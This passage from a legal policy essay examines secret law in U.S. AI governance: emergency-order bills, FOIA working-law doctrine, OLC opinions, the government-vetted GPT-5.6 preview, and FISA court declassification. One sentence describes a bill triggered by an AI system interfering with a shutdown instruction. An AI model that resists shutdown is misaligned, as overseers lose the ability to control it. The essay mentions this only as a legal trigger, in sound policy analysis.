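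The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, at which the government would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that the evidence was adequate. A final order would require written findings and lapse after 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times with new findings. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days. Courts could review final orders, but could hear only constitutional claims before a final order was issued.

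Under the bill, the Secretary would have to publish final orders and describe and justify any redactions, but provisional orders would stay unpublished. The restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed all of it through an unpublished provisional order. Commerce would still have had to publish its decisions to lift the restriction, because the bill covers any written decision to rescind an order in whole or in part. If a provisional order expired after 45 days without being rescinded, nothing would be published.

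Under the bill, officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these procedures. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls them the "exclusive means". But an official could avoid the procedures by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which the June letter cited. A developer that received such a letter could sue and argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but this would be hard to prove without internal documents.

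The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after certain incidents, such as the system interfering with an instruction to shut down. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report or expiry date for the order, and it does not require the government to publish the order or the report.

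However, the company would have to tell users what it could about the order as soon as practicable. For a popular service, this would make the order public almost at once, probably sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. Users would learn how the order affected them but not necessarily the legal interpretation behind it.

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. Both date from 23 July 2026, according to the House's official bill record for the former and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the latter. LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety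 bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act by late November. The clauses on publication could therefore change. Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

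### An imaginary ruling

Suppose a public rule requires developers to submit for review any model that scores above a stated threshold on hacking tests. An imaginary company, Larkspur, has a model that exceeds the threshold only when it can use software tools. The regulator writes privately to Larkspur that tests with tools do not count, so Larkspur releases the model without a review. The regulator intends to give the next developer the same answer.

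The company's name, the scores and the test questions are secret facts, but the statement that tests with tools do not count is a secret rule. The table shows how each set of conditions applies to the letter, assuming that no public court decision supports the regulator's interpretation.

| Condition | What the public would see | When | Who else could read the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudesill | A notice that a secret ruling exists; later the ruling, unless it expires or officials renew its secrecy | March 2027; about March 2031 | All members of Congress |
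| Goitein's ban on unsupported interpretations | The ruling, without Larkspur's name or scores | March 2027 | Not needed, since the ruling is public |
| Goitein, if the ban did not apply and the panel approved secrecy | An index entry with the date and subject; later the ruling | March 2027; March 2039 at the latest | All members of Congress and the inspector general |
| Manes | Notice of the ruling and as much detail as security allows | At the start, with more if a court orders it | A judge, if someone sues |
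| British signposting test | A general account of which tests officials leave out | Before officials apply the ruling | An oversight body |
| Emergency-order clauses of the two House bills | Nothing, because the ruling restricts no model | Never | Nobody outside the regulator and Larkspur |

Conner's proposal would not cover the letter either, because it also concerns restrictions. This is a serious gap, since a company that receives a favourable ruling has no reason to complain about it. Those with reason to object are competitors that submitted similar models and members of the public whom the model might endanger, and none of them knows about the letter.

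Under Goitein's ban, a security researcher could point out in March 2027 that criminals also use software tools, so the excluded tests may be the most realistic. Under Rudesill's notice requirement, the researcher would know only that a ruling existed and would have to persuade a member of Congress to read it. The member might see the problem but could not explain it in public without revealing the rule.

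### Objections from both sides

Defenders of secrecy can object that even a notice reveals too much. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so if a notice about the hacking threshold appeared a week before Larkspur's launch, competitors could guess whom it concerned. They might also guess that the model had come close to the threshold. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing notices every three months and describing their subjects broadly, but with that delay the model might be in wide use before anyone knew to ask about the ruling.

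The objection is stronger against publishing the rule itself. Once developers know that tests with tools do not count, they can avoid the review by building models that are dangerous only with tools. But Larkspur already knows the rule, and the next company to ask will learn it too. If the rule is that easy to exploit, the regulator would do better to change it than to keep it secret.

Opponents of secret law worry that setting conditions would make it respectable. Officials who now have to defend secrecy as an exception could say that they had followed the approved procedure. Goitein warns that if the government may occasionally keep a law secret, "the inch that this permission affords will inevitably become a mile". Manes admits that Congress, once forced to decide, might give the executive broad power to make secret law. The British case lends the worry some support, because a court approved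 GCHQ's unpublished arrangements after the government released only a short summary of them.

A complete ban would be simpler, but officials would still have to obey it, and without an index or outside access nobody could easily tell whether they did. For AI, Goitein's conditions come close to a ban because so few interpretations have public case law behind them. Goitein treats the conditions as an experiment in which outsiders would compare the number of secret rules in the index with the number of published ones. If secrecy became common, Congress or the president would tighten the limits or ban secret law altogether. The comparison depends on agencies listing every secret rule, but a regulator that answered Larkspur by telephone might have no document to list.

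## When confidential advice or a voluntary rule counts as binding

Limits on secret law apply only if the secret material is law, and the government often says it isn't. It describes OLC's opinions as advice to the agencies that ask for them, and the 2026 AI framework as an offer that developers can turn down. If both descriptions are right, neither the opinions nor the framework is secret law under Rudesill's definition, because nobody has to comply with them.

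American judges have considered whether confidential advice is binding for fifty years, mostly in FOIA lawsuits. They have said much less about voluntary terms that a company may be afraid to refuse.

### Working law

Exemption 5 protects officials' frank discussions before they make a decision. Once they have decided, publishing their reasons does less harm to such discussions, and the public has a stronger interest in knowing why the agency acted.

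The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction a rule in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). A person who accuses an employer or a union of an unfair labour practice gets a hearing before the National Labor Relations Board only if the board's General Counsel agrees to bring the case. When a regional office needed guidance, or someone appealed its refusal to act, the General Counsel's staff wrote a memorandum with legal reasons and instructions. The retailer Sears asked for some of these memoranda, arguing that they were the only source of the agency's law on certain issues.

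The court divided the memoranda by outcome. If the General Counsel refused to bring a case, nobody could review the refusal, so the memorandum explaining it was a final opinion and the agency had to disclose it. If the General Counsel went ahead, the board still had to decide the case, so the memorandum was a lawyer's preparation for litigation and stayed privileged. The legal reasons would come out at the hearing anyway.

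The court thought the public had little interest in the reasons for a policy an agency had rejected, but was "vitally concerned" with the reasons for a policy it had adopted. The court called the reasons for an adopted policy the agency's "working law".

Privileged advice can become working law if the agency adopts it. Under *Sears*, an official who expressly adopts an internal memorandum in a final opinion gives up the protection of Exemption 5. The justices doubted that this would make staff less candid, since people usually like others to know that the agency took their suggestion. But agreeing with a memorandum's conclusion does not count as adopting it. In a companion case about excess profits on government contracts, the U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence that a board had adopted the reasoning in its staff's reports, even when it reached the same result.

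*Sears* does not prevent all secret law. Adopting a document removes only its protection under Exemption 5, so an agency can still withhold it if, for example, it is properly classified. And FOIA does not require officials to write down reasons they never recorded.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, extended the doctrine to less formal documents in *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), so an agency cannot keep its working law secret just by labelling it advice. Lawyers in the department's regional offices had written memoranda for auditors who checked whether oil companies were obeying price controls. The department argued that this advice bound nobody, but its staff used the memoranda as precedents, and the court ordered the department to release them. It added that advice can lose its protection if an agency uses it in dealing with the public.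 In later cases the same court applied this approach to legal conclusions that the tax service's lawyers sent to field staff, "even if those conclusions are not formally binding".

### OLC's advice to other agencies

This doctrine is harder to apply to OLC's opinions because one office writes the opinion and another acts on it. Judges have reasoned differently about when such an opinion must be disclosed.

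In *Brennan Center v. Department of Justice* (2012), the plaintiffs wanted three OLC memoranda about a funding condition set by Congress. Groups that received federal money for fighting AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Federal agencies at first did not apply the condition to American groups, and officials publicly attributed this to OLC's advice about the Constitution. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, asked whether the agencies had adopted the memoranda. It ordered the government to release the one containing the advice that officials had cited, but let it withhold the other two.

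*New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014) concerned an OLC memorandum on the legality of killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the United States killed with a drone in Yemen in 2011. The Second Circuit ordered the government to release the memorandum's legal analysis, with some passages removed, because the government had given up its right to keep it secret. Senior officials had repeatedly defended the legality of such killings in public, and the Justice Department had released a white paper with much of the same reasoning. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the memorandum was working law. David Barron, then the acting head of OLC, had signed the memorandum on 16 July 2010, which is also the date of the manual that set a presumption in favour of publishing significant opinions.

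The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *EFF v. Department of Justice* (2014), a case about an OLC opinion on when the FBI could obtain customers' call records from phone companies. According to EFF, the digital rights group that sued for the opinion, OLC had concluded that the FBI could sometimes do this without legal process or an emergency, and the Justice Department would not name the statute OLC relied on. The court held that the government could withhold the whole opinion because the FBI had not adopted it as its own. It reasoned that OLC could tell the FBI what was lawful but could not decide the FBI's policy.

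These results give officials a reason not to mention the advice they follow. The government had to release the funding memorandum and the drone memorandum largely because officials had used the advice to defend their actions in public. An agency that follows OLC's advice without mentioning it is much less likely to have to release it. In principle, a requester can show that the agency adopted an opinion through its conduct, but would have to prove that officials were using a document nobody outside the government had read.

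### Whether OLC must publish without being asked

Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, tried to avoid this problem by relying on the part of FOIA that requires agencies to publish certain records without being asked. These include final opinions in decided cases and the policies and interpretations an agency has adopted. The group sued in 2016 for all of OLC's formal opinions. After a trial judge dismissed that claim, it narrowed the suit to opinions that settle disputes between agencies, determine private rights, or explain what the law requires an agency to do.

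In 2024 another trial judge ordered OLC to publish its opinions on disputes between agencies, because its procedure looked much like a court's. OLC collects a written argument from each side, considers them impartially and treats its answer as a precedent. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in October 2025 in *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, and the group lost on all three categories. Judge Florence Pan wrote that OLC does not decide "cases" because its opinions give advice about the future and do not order anyone to do anything. For example, OLC once concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency could fine other federal agencies, but the opinion did not require the EPA to do so.

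The group also argued that agencies adopt OLC's opinions in advance when they promise in writing to follow them. The court replied that an agency adopts an opinion only when it acts on it. The Justice Department conceded that every OLC opinion is by custom treated as "controlling, authoritative, and binding", but under the court's earlier decisions this was not enough.

The court's reasoning works well for opinions that give an agency several lawful choices. It is less convincing when OLC tells an agency that a statute requires it to pay a benefit or grant a permit, because the agency then has no policy choice to make. Such an opinion can determine what every official must do and still not be the agency's working law until someone acts on it. The 2025 executive order that made the Attorney General's legal opinions controlling probably does not change this, because the court already assumed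 that the opinions were controlling when it ruled against the group.

Under the ruling, a requester can still seek a particular OLC opinion once an agency has applied it. The court did not decide whether OLC itself adopts the interpretations in its opinions, because the group had not properly raised that argument. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with the result but would have dismissed the suit because she thought the group lacked standing.

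The Knight Institute represented the group. Alex Abdo, the institute's litigation director, called the ruling "disappointing and frustrating" in the institute's statement. The institute's page on the lawsuit, *Campaign for Accountability v. DOJ*, lists the case as concluded.

### The working-law test and the AI framework

Unlike an OLC opinion, the framework comes from the officials who run the programme, so *EFF* is less of an obstacle. The government could still argue that the framework has no legal force because no developer has to join, but *Coastal States* makes that a weak argument under FOIA. FOIA covers policies as well as commands, so the framework could be working law if officials use it to decide which models to test and who gets early access.

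The timing is less clear. According to Axios, the White House announced that it had finished the framework but would not say when companies would start using it. *White House Calls AI Giants to a Closed-Door Meeting* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, says that participants in the 4 August industry meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Even if the text was still a draft then, the claim that it was part of a deliberation would be much weaker once officials had used it to review a model.

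The government would also have difficulty withholding the companies' comments on the draft under Exemption 5. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department, because the tribes were advancing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI developers are in a similar position when they negotiate the terms of their own review.

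Even if a court found that the framework was working law, it might still not be released, because the government has claimed other exemptions and privileges too. Courts have allowed the presidential communications privilege to cover final decisions as well as the advice that preceded them. In 2013, however, a trial judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely outside the White House. The judge also objected to governing by secret law. The AI framework has circulated further than that directive, since officials have shown it to private companies.

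An OLC opinion on the government's authority to create the framework would be harder to obtain. Executive Order 14409 cites no such opinion, so a requester could rely on *Brennan Center* only if officials had publicly relied on one elsewhere. Commerce's reasons for its June letter to Anthropic may be easier to obtain, because Commerce had the power to make that decision and did so. If an internal memorandum records why the department treated the use of a model as an export, it resembles the memoranda that the labour board had to disclose in *Sears*. The case for release would be stronger if export officials now consult that memorandum when they consider other models.

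### The staged release of GPT-5.6

A document can be working law because officials follow it, even if it requires nothing of companies. There is a separate dispute over whether developers are in practice bound to cooperate. Much of the public evidence comes from June and July 2026, before the framework was finished.

Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any mandatory licence on 2 June, and Commerce imposed its export restriction on Anthropic ten days later. On 18 June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervened case by case without spelling out the rules. OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-5.6, its most capable family of models. Quartz (2026) reported that both the company and the administration thought it was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

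The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

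OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, presented the preview as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. It also said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept useful tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

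During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed two days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, but he did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

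Critics said this amounted to a licensing system, because a company had shown the government its product, submitted it for testing, changed it, and waited for approval to sell it widely. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system "informal" licensing with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, had already described the government's use of existing legal powers as a "backdoor licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that once the White House judges a model to be a security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse. A legal briefing on Mondaq made a similar prediction from the order's text alone, because a developer that stayed out could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

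Conner argues that Commerce's order restricting Anthropic's model was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI must have taken note of it. This is a reasonable inference. Officials considered OpenAI's model as capable as the one they had restricted two weeks earlier with almost no warning to Anthropic, so OpenAI could tell that the government might use export controls even if nobody mentioned them.

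### The evidence that developers are free to refuse

The White House denies that it cleared GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. Legally, the order supports this, since it does not require anyone to submit a model and sets no penalty for declining a review.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Altman later said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. A company that needs the government's goodwill has a reason to speak politely about it, so these statements are not strong evidence that OpenAI cooperated freely. But OpenAI also criticised the arrangement on the day it began, which suggests it was not afraid to disagree in public.

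Some developers may cooperate because they think the government should review their models. Yicai reported that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block the release of a high-risk model. If so, Anthropic's participation in a voluntary review would be weak evidence that it felt forced to take part. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also signed separate safety commitments with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described this as self-regulation, so the administration was still seeking promises from the industry as well as using its legal powers.

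The action against Anthropic is also an imperfect example of punishment for refusing a review. The framework did not exist in June, and Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak. The order shows that officials could stop a model they considered dangerous, but not that they would stop one because its developer had declined to cooperate. Conner goes further, writing that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. His better evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after a dispute over a contract for classified work, but that dispute concerned what the government would buy rather than what Anthropic could release.

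Part of the disagreement is about the word "licence". The White House uses it to mean permission that the law requires, while its critics use it to mean permission that a sensible company would not proceed without. OpenAI could have had good reason to wait for permission even if the law did not require it.

### Facts that would settle the question

Courts have tests for whether something called voluntary is in practice compulsory, although they developed them for other kinds of cases. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit treated a guidance document as binding in practice because the agency acted as if it were, and led companies and state regulators to expect trouble if they ignored it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when an official's pressure on private companies becomes unconstitutional coercion. Judges in such cases look at the official's tone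 and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

*Vullo* was about free speech, so it would not directly decide a dispute over an AI release, but its questions fit the request to OpenAI well. The government plainly had power over the company. Altman's post shows that OpenAI changed its plans reluctantly, but not that it felt threatened. The tone of the request and any warning that came with it are not public. If an official mentioned export controls while asking for a limited release, the claim that OpenAI could freely refuse would be very hard to defend. The messages to AI labs that the government is withholding from Protect Democracy might show whether an official made such a threat.

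The most useful evidence would come from a developer that declined review. If a company released a covered model without offering it for review and the government did nothing, that would strongly support the White House's account, especially if it happened more than once. If Commerce instead sent the company an export letter a few days later, the review would look compulsory. But officials might have had a real security concern about that model, so it would help to know how they had treated an equally capable model whose developer took part.

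OpenAI kept to its limited preview until the reported clearance, so its case does not show what would have happened if it had launched earlier. Outsiders could judge much more easily whether officials' advice was binding if officials refused to clear a model, especially if the developer released it anyway. A rule denying federal contracts or export licences to companies outside the review would be a penalty, even if the framework did not mention one.

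The framework's text also matters, because a developer that joins voluntarily may not be free to leave. If companies sign the terms as a contract, they are legally bound to keep them. A clause that let the government delay a launch after the review had started would then bind the developer, and a nondisclosure clause could prevent it from telling anyone.

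## Whether legal reasoning can be published without the secret facts

In its October letter to Protect Democracy, the government said it could not release any part of 60 pages of records about its AI programmes. Intelligence officials used to make much the same claim about the rulings of the FISA court. They have since published many of those rulings with passages blacked out, so readers can compare the claim with the results.

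### The claim that nothing readable would remain

In 2010, after complaints about secret law, the Justice Department and ODNI set up a process to declassify the FISA court's important legal rulings. Two years later it had declassified none, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results* (2012). A senior intelligence official said in Secrecy News' *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify* (2013) that officials had tried, but that no intelligible text of any consequence was left once they removed the operational details.

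The FISA court was also doubtful. Early in 2013, four senators asked it to write summaries that separated the legal analysis from the classified facts. Reggie Walton, the presiding judge, replied in March that there were "serious obstacles". The Federation's *FISA Court Says It Cannot Easily Summarize Opinions* reports that he expected summaries to lose legal nuance and cause misunderstanding, and that he thought it awkward for current judges to summarise their predecessors' opinions. He also thought redaction would leave "a remnant void of much or any useful meaning", according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Secret Court Resists Releasing Surveillance Opinions*.

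At least one judge outside the FISA court had checked a claim of this kind and accepted it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued to obtain a government report on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. In May 2012, Judge William Pauley read the report in private and ruled that the government could withhold all of it because he found the secret and harmless parts too intertwined to separate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. FBI*. His ruling is better evidence for the officials than their own word, since he had seen the text.

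Some people doubted the claim at the time. emptywheel's *It's Hard to Summarize Opinions Pertaining to Two Purportedly Unrelated Laws* (2013) pointed to a 2001 OLC opinion on warrantless wiretapping. The government had cut the opinion from 21 pages to 183 words, but a reader could still tell that John Yoo, who wrote it, thought Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct such searches for national security. A text that short can convey a conclusion, but it doesn't let readers judge the argument for it.

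In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order for the bulk collection of phone records, and the government began to release more material. EFF had asked for an October 2011 FISA court opinion about surveillance of foreign targets and first received a heavily redacted copy. The copy released after the leaks had far fewer redactions, and about half of its 81 pages had less than a line blacked out, Courthouse News reported.

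The government also changed its position on a February 2013 opinion that interpreted Section 215. That November it told the FISA court that the opinion had to be withheld "in full" but gave no reason, so the court ordered it to explain. A month later the government said it would not object to publishing some parts. Judge Dennis Saylor writes in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order Directing Declassification of Redacted Opinion*, from August 2014, that the court's staff then asked why some of the proposed redactions had to be so broad, and the government gave up every redaction the court had questioned.

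The remaining redactions covered the person under investigation, that person's activities and associates, the records the government wanted and who held them, and specific intelligence sources and methods. Saylor acknowledged that a redacted opinion can confuse readers, but he thought this one would help people understand the court's reasoning.

These releases do not show that officials were dishonest before 2013. The leaks and the government's response to them had made many operational facts public, which the court gave as a reason light redaction might now be feasible. That reason applies less well to the February 2013 opinion, which discussed a continuing counterterrorism investigation of one person. The government found publishable text in that opinion within a month of a judge asking for an explanation.

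### What section 402 requires

Congress required publication in section 402 of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The current text is in section 1872 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

Subsection (a) covers every decision, order or opinion of the FISA court, or of the court that hears appeals from it, that includes a "significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". This includes new interpretations of "specific selection term", the phrase that limits the government to requesting records about an identified person, account or device. The section does not name anyone to decide whether an interpretation is significant. In practice, that leaves the decision largely to officials, so outsiders might never hear of a ruling that officials considered routine.

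The Director of National Intelligence must review each of these rulings for declassification and must consult the Attorney General, even though the Justice Department argued the case for the government and may have lost. The judges who wrote the ruling have no formal part in the review.

After the review, the director must publish the ruling "to the greatest extent practicable". Subsection (b) allows publication in redacted form and sets no minimum for how much must stay readable.

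Under subsection (c), the director may waive publication if necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. The director must then publish an unclassified statement, written by the Attorney General, that summarises the court's interpretation. As far as national security permits, the statement must also describe the context and the legal authorities behind the decision. Senator Jeff Merkley had proposed similar summaries in 2012, but the Senate rejected his amendment. The intelligence official who spoke to Secrecy News had also objected that a Justice Department summary would give only the administration's understanding of a ruling. To address this, Congress required each statement to specify that it is not part of the court's opinion.

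The original section had no deadline. In April 2024 Congress added one in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which gives the director 180 days from "the commencement of such review". The period therefore runs from the start of the review rather than from the ruling, and the section sets no date by which a review must begin and no penalty for missing the deadline.

Congress does not appear to have changed the duty to publish rulings in 2026. It did let Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expire on 12 June, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Title VII included Section 702, which allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The duty to publish is in Title VI, so it remains in force.

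### How much the government has published

Before the Snowden leaks, the public had only a handful of FISA court opinions, including two from 2002 and one from 2008. The record has been much better since, especially for the court's usually annual rulings approving the Section 702 programme. Senator Ron Wyden, a persistent critic of the programme, told the Senate in April 2026 that the government had come around to declassifying these rulings every year, according to Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

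| FISA court ruling | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011, on surveillance of foreign targets | 2013, in its lightly redacted form | About two years |
| February 2013, on Section 215 | After an order of August 2014 | About 18 months |
| 2022, on which companies must assist (exact date redacted) | 23 August 2023 | At least seven months |
| January 2025, on individual surveillance orders | 11 July 2025 | About six months |
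| 18 March 2025, approving Section 702 surveillance | 12 September 2025 | 178 days |
| 17 March 2026, approving Section 702 surveillance | Not by 25 November 2026 | More than 250 days |

The two releases from 2025 suggest that the deadline worked at first. ODNI (2025) published the March 2025 ruling and the rules for choosing targets and searching the data two days before the 180-day deadline. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* lists the ruling as one of three Section 702 orders the court issued that year.

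The redacted ruling also disclosed enough for people to debate it without knowing the names of surveillance targets. It described a tool that FBI agents used to filter the data, and the Brennan Center concluded from it that abuses were probably going undetected. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, took a more favourable view, based on a report by a federal privacy board. The board found that the FBI had followed the newest search rules 98.5 percent of the time, and that its searches for Americans' information had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025.

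The record is worse for older rulings. In October 2016 the ACLU identified 23 opinions with new or significant interpretations that were still secret. It found them through references in press reports and published opinions. According to The Intercept's *ACLU Wants 23 Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public*, they dealt with the government's use of malware, its attempts to make technology companies get around encryption, and the CIA's bulk collection of financial records. Goitein's count of 25 to 30 significant rulings from 2003 to 2013 came out the same week. The two counts can't be added together because they probably overlap and Goitein's doesn't identify individual rulings.

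The government maintained that section 402 does not apply to rulings from before the act. The section covers "each" ruling and gives no starting date, but courts usually presume that a new law does not apply retroactively. The government has since released dozens of older opinions because EFF sued for them under FOIA, while withholding a few in full. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of these were on Goitein's list, because it had no titles or dates. The ACLU asked the FISA court to release the 23 opinions it sought, and lost.

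### The overdue ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance but objected to some of the tools analysts used to sort through messages. One filter reportedly let them find Americans' information in a way the court thought should count as a "query", which would give those Americans extra protection. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department appealed because the ruling stopped agencies from using certain tools.

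The ruling matters even more because Section 702 has expired. Surveillance can continue until March 2027 under transitional rules that keep existing court orders in force, so a secret ruling now sets the terms for the whole programme. Members of Congress can read the ruling but cannot discuss it with voters. Representative Thomas Massie read it in April and then posted that he had also read a letter by Wyden "describing a secret government interpretation of FISA law", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He could tell the public that this interpretation existed and that he would vote against renewing Section 702, but not what the interpretation was.

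The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee asked officials around the start of May to publish the ruling within 15 days. In their letter, which Sen. Wyden's office quoted in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, they noted that a declassification review was already under way. Officials did not release the ruling within 15 days or by 13 September, the legal deadline according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

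That date is 180 days after the ruling, but the statute counts from the start of the review. Officials might have used the difference as an excuse in September, although VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026) reported that the administration's own documents promise a review "within 180 days of issuance". Wyden read the committee leaders' letter to the Senate on 30 April, so if they were right that the review had begun, the 180 days ended by 27 October and the difference is no longer an excuse.

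Starks (2026) reported in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* that the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, had promised lawmakers he would meet the deadline. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the group's announcement.

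Section 402 makes no exception for appeals, though the government may be waiting for the appeal to finish. The government apparently hasn't used the waiver either, which would require a public summary. Some details of how the tools work may well be secret, but the main legal question seems to be what counts as a query. The government had already published a ruling in 2025 that discussed an FBI filtering tool, so it could probably publish at least the court's answer to that question.

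### A redaction that hid the scope of a law

The government may publish a ruling on time but still black out the words that matter most to other people. It did this with the definition of an "electronic communication service provider", the kind of company that had to help with Section 702 surveillance.

The original definition covered telephone carriers, providers of electronic communication services such as email, and providers of remote computing services such as online storage. It also covered any other communication service provider with access to communications as they were sent or stored. A company that received an order, called a directive, had to help immediately unless it persuaded the FISA court to change or cancel the order.

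One company challenged its directive. It offered at least two categories of service and seems to have accepted that the definition covered one of them, according to emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023). For the other, it argued that it was not an electronic communication service provider. In 2022 the FISA court agreed, finding that the company was not acting as such a provider in that part of its business and did not have access to communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. The court changed the directive, and the government appealed.

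In 2023 the appeal court upheld the ruling and held that the definition depends on "the service being rendered-and nothing else about the provider". For example, a company that runs an email service and also rents out office space would be a provider when it handles email but not when it acts as a landlord.

ODNI published both rulings on 23 August 2023 (*Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*). Readers could follow the service-by-service test, but the government had blacked out the name of the only company known to have passed it, the nature of the disputed service and the court's changes to the directive. In a copy of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISC Opinion Dated Redacted 2022* (2023) released under FOIA, codes beside the gaps show that officials relied mainly on Exemptions 1 and 3, which cover classified information and information protected by other statutes. The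 law firm ZwillGen (2023) explained the rulings to other companies, which had an interest in knowing whether they could receive such an order.

Officials had a sensible reason for keeping the company's name secret. If a foreign target knew that the government could not use Section 702 against a particular service, the target might switch to that service.

The redaction became a much bigger problem when the government asked Congress to change the law. In April 2024, Congress rewrote the catch-all, dropping the word "communication" from "communication service provider". The new version covered any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, even if it has no access to the communications themselves. Congress exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, but Wyden and other critics warned that the wording could still cover commercial landlords,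 or businesses that do repairs or cleaning near office equipment.

The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned data centres. If so, Congress could have named data centres in the statute, and the public could have debated whether to include them. Instead, legislators wrote a very broad clause that did not reveal which kind of business they had in mind. The Justice Department promised in a letter to apply the clause only to the type of provider in the court case. But officials had redacted that type, so people outside government could not tell how far the promise limited the law or whether officials were keeping it.

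In 2024 the Senate intelligence committee approved language to narrow the clause, but Congress did not enact it. A newer bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. Now that Title VII is gone, the definition matters only for directives still in force, unless Congress revives Title VII.

The kind of business involved in the court case was a fact about one company, but after Congress changed the law, it determined who had to obey. Officials who redact a ruling may not foresee such a change, so they would need to reconsider old redactions when Congress takes up the subject.

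### The claim to a constitutional right of access

The ACLU tried to make publication a constitutional right rather than leave it to officials. In October 2016, the ACLU and a Yale Law School clinic asked the FISA court to release the 23 opinions. They relied on the First Amendment right of access that the Supreme Court had recognised for criminal trials.

The FISA court had rejected similar claims in 2007 and 2008, and Saylor wrote in 2014 that there was "substantial reason to doubt" the right of access extended to its opinions. The right depends partly on tradition, so the government could argue that the court had worked in secret since 1978 and had no tradition of openness. In an earlier case, the ACLU called this argument "dizzyingly circular" (Justia, *Misc. 13-02 Reply Brief in Support*, 2013). The ACLU argued that the relevant tradition was that of courts in general, which publish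 their legal rulings. It did not ask for the names of targets or other properly classified information.

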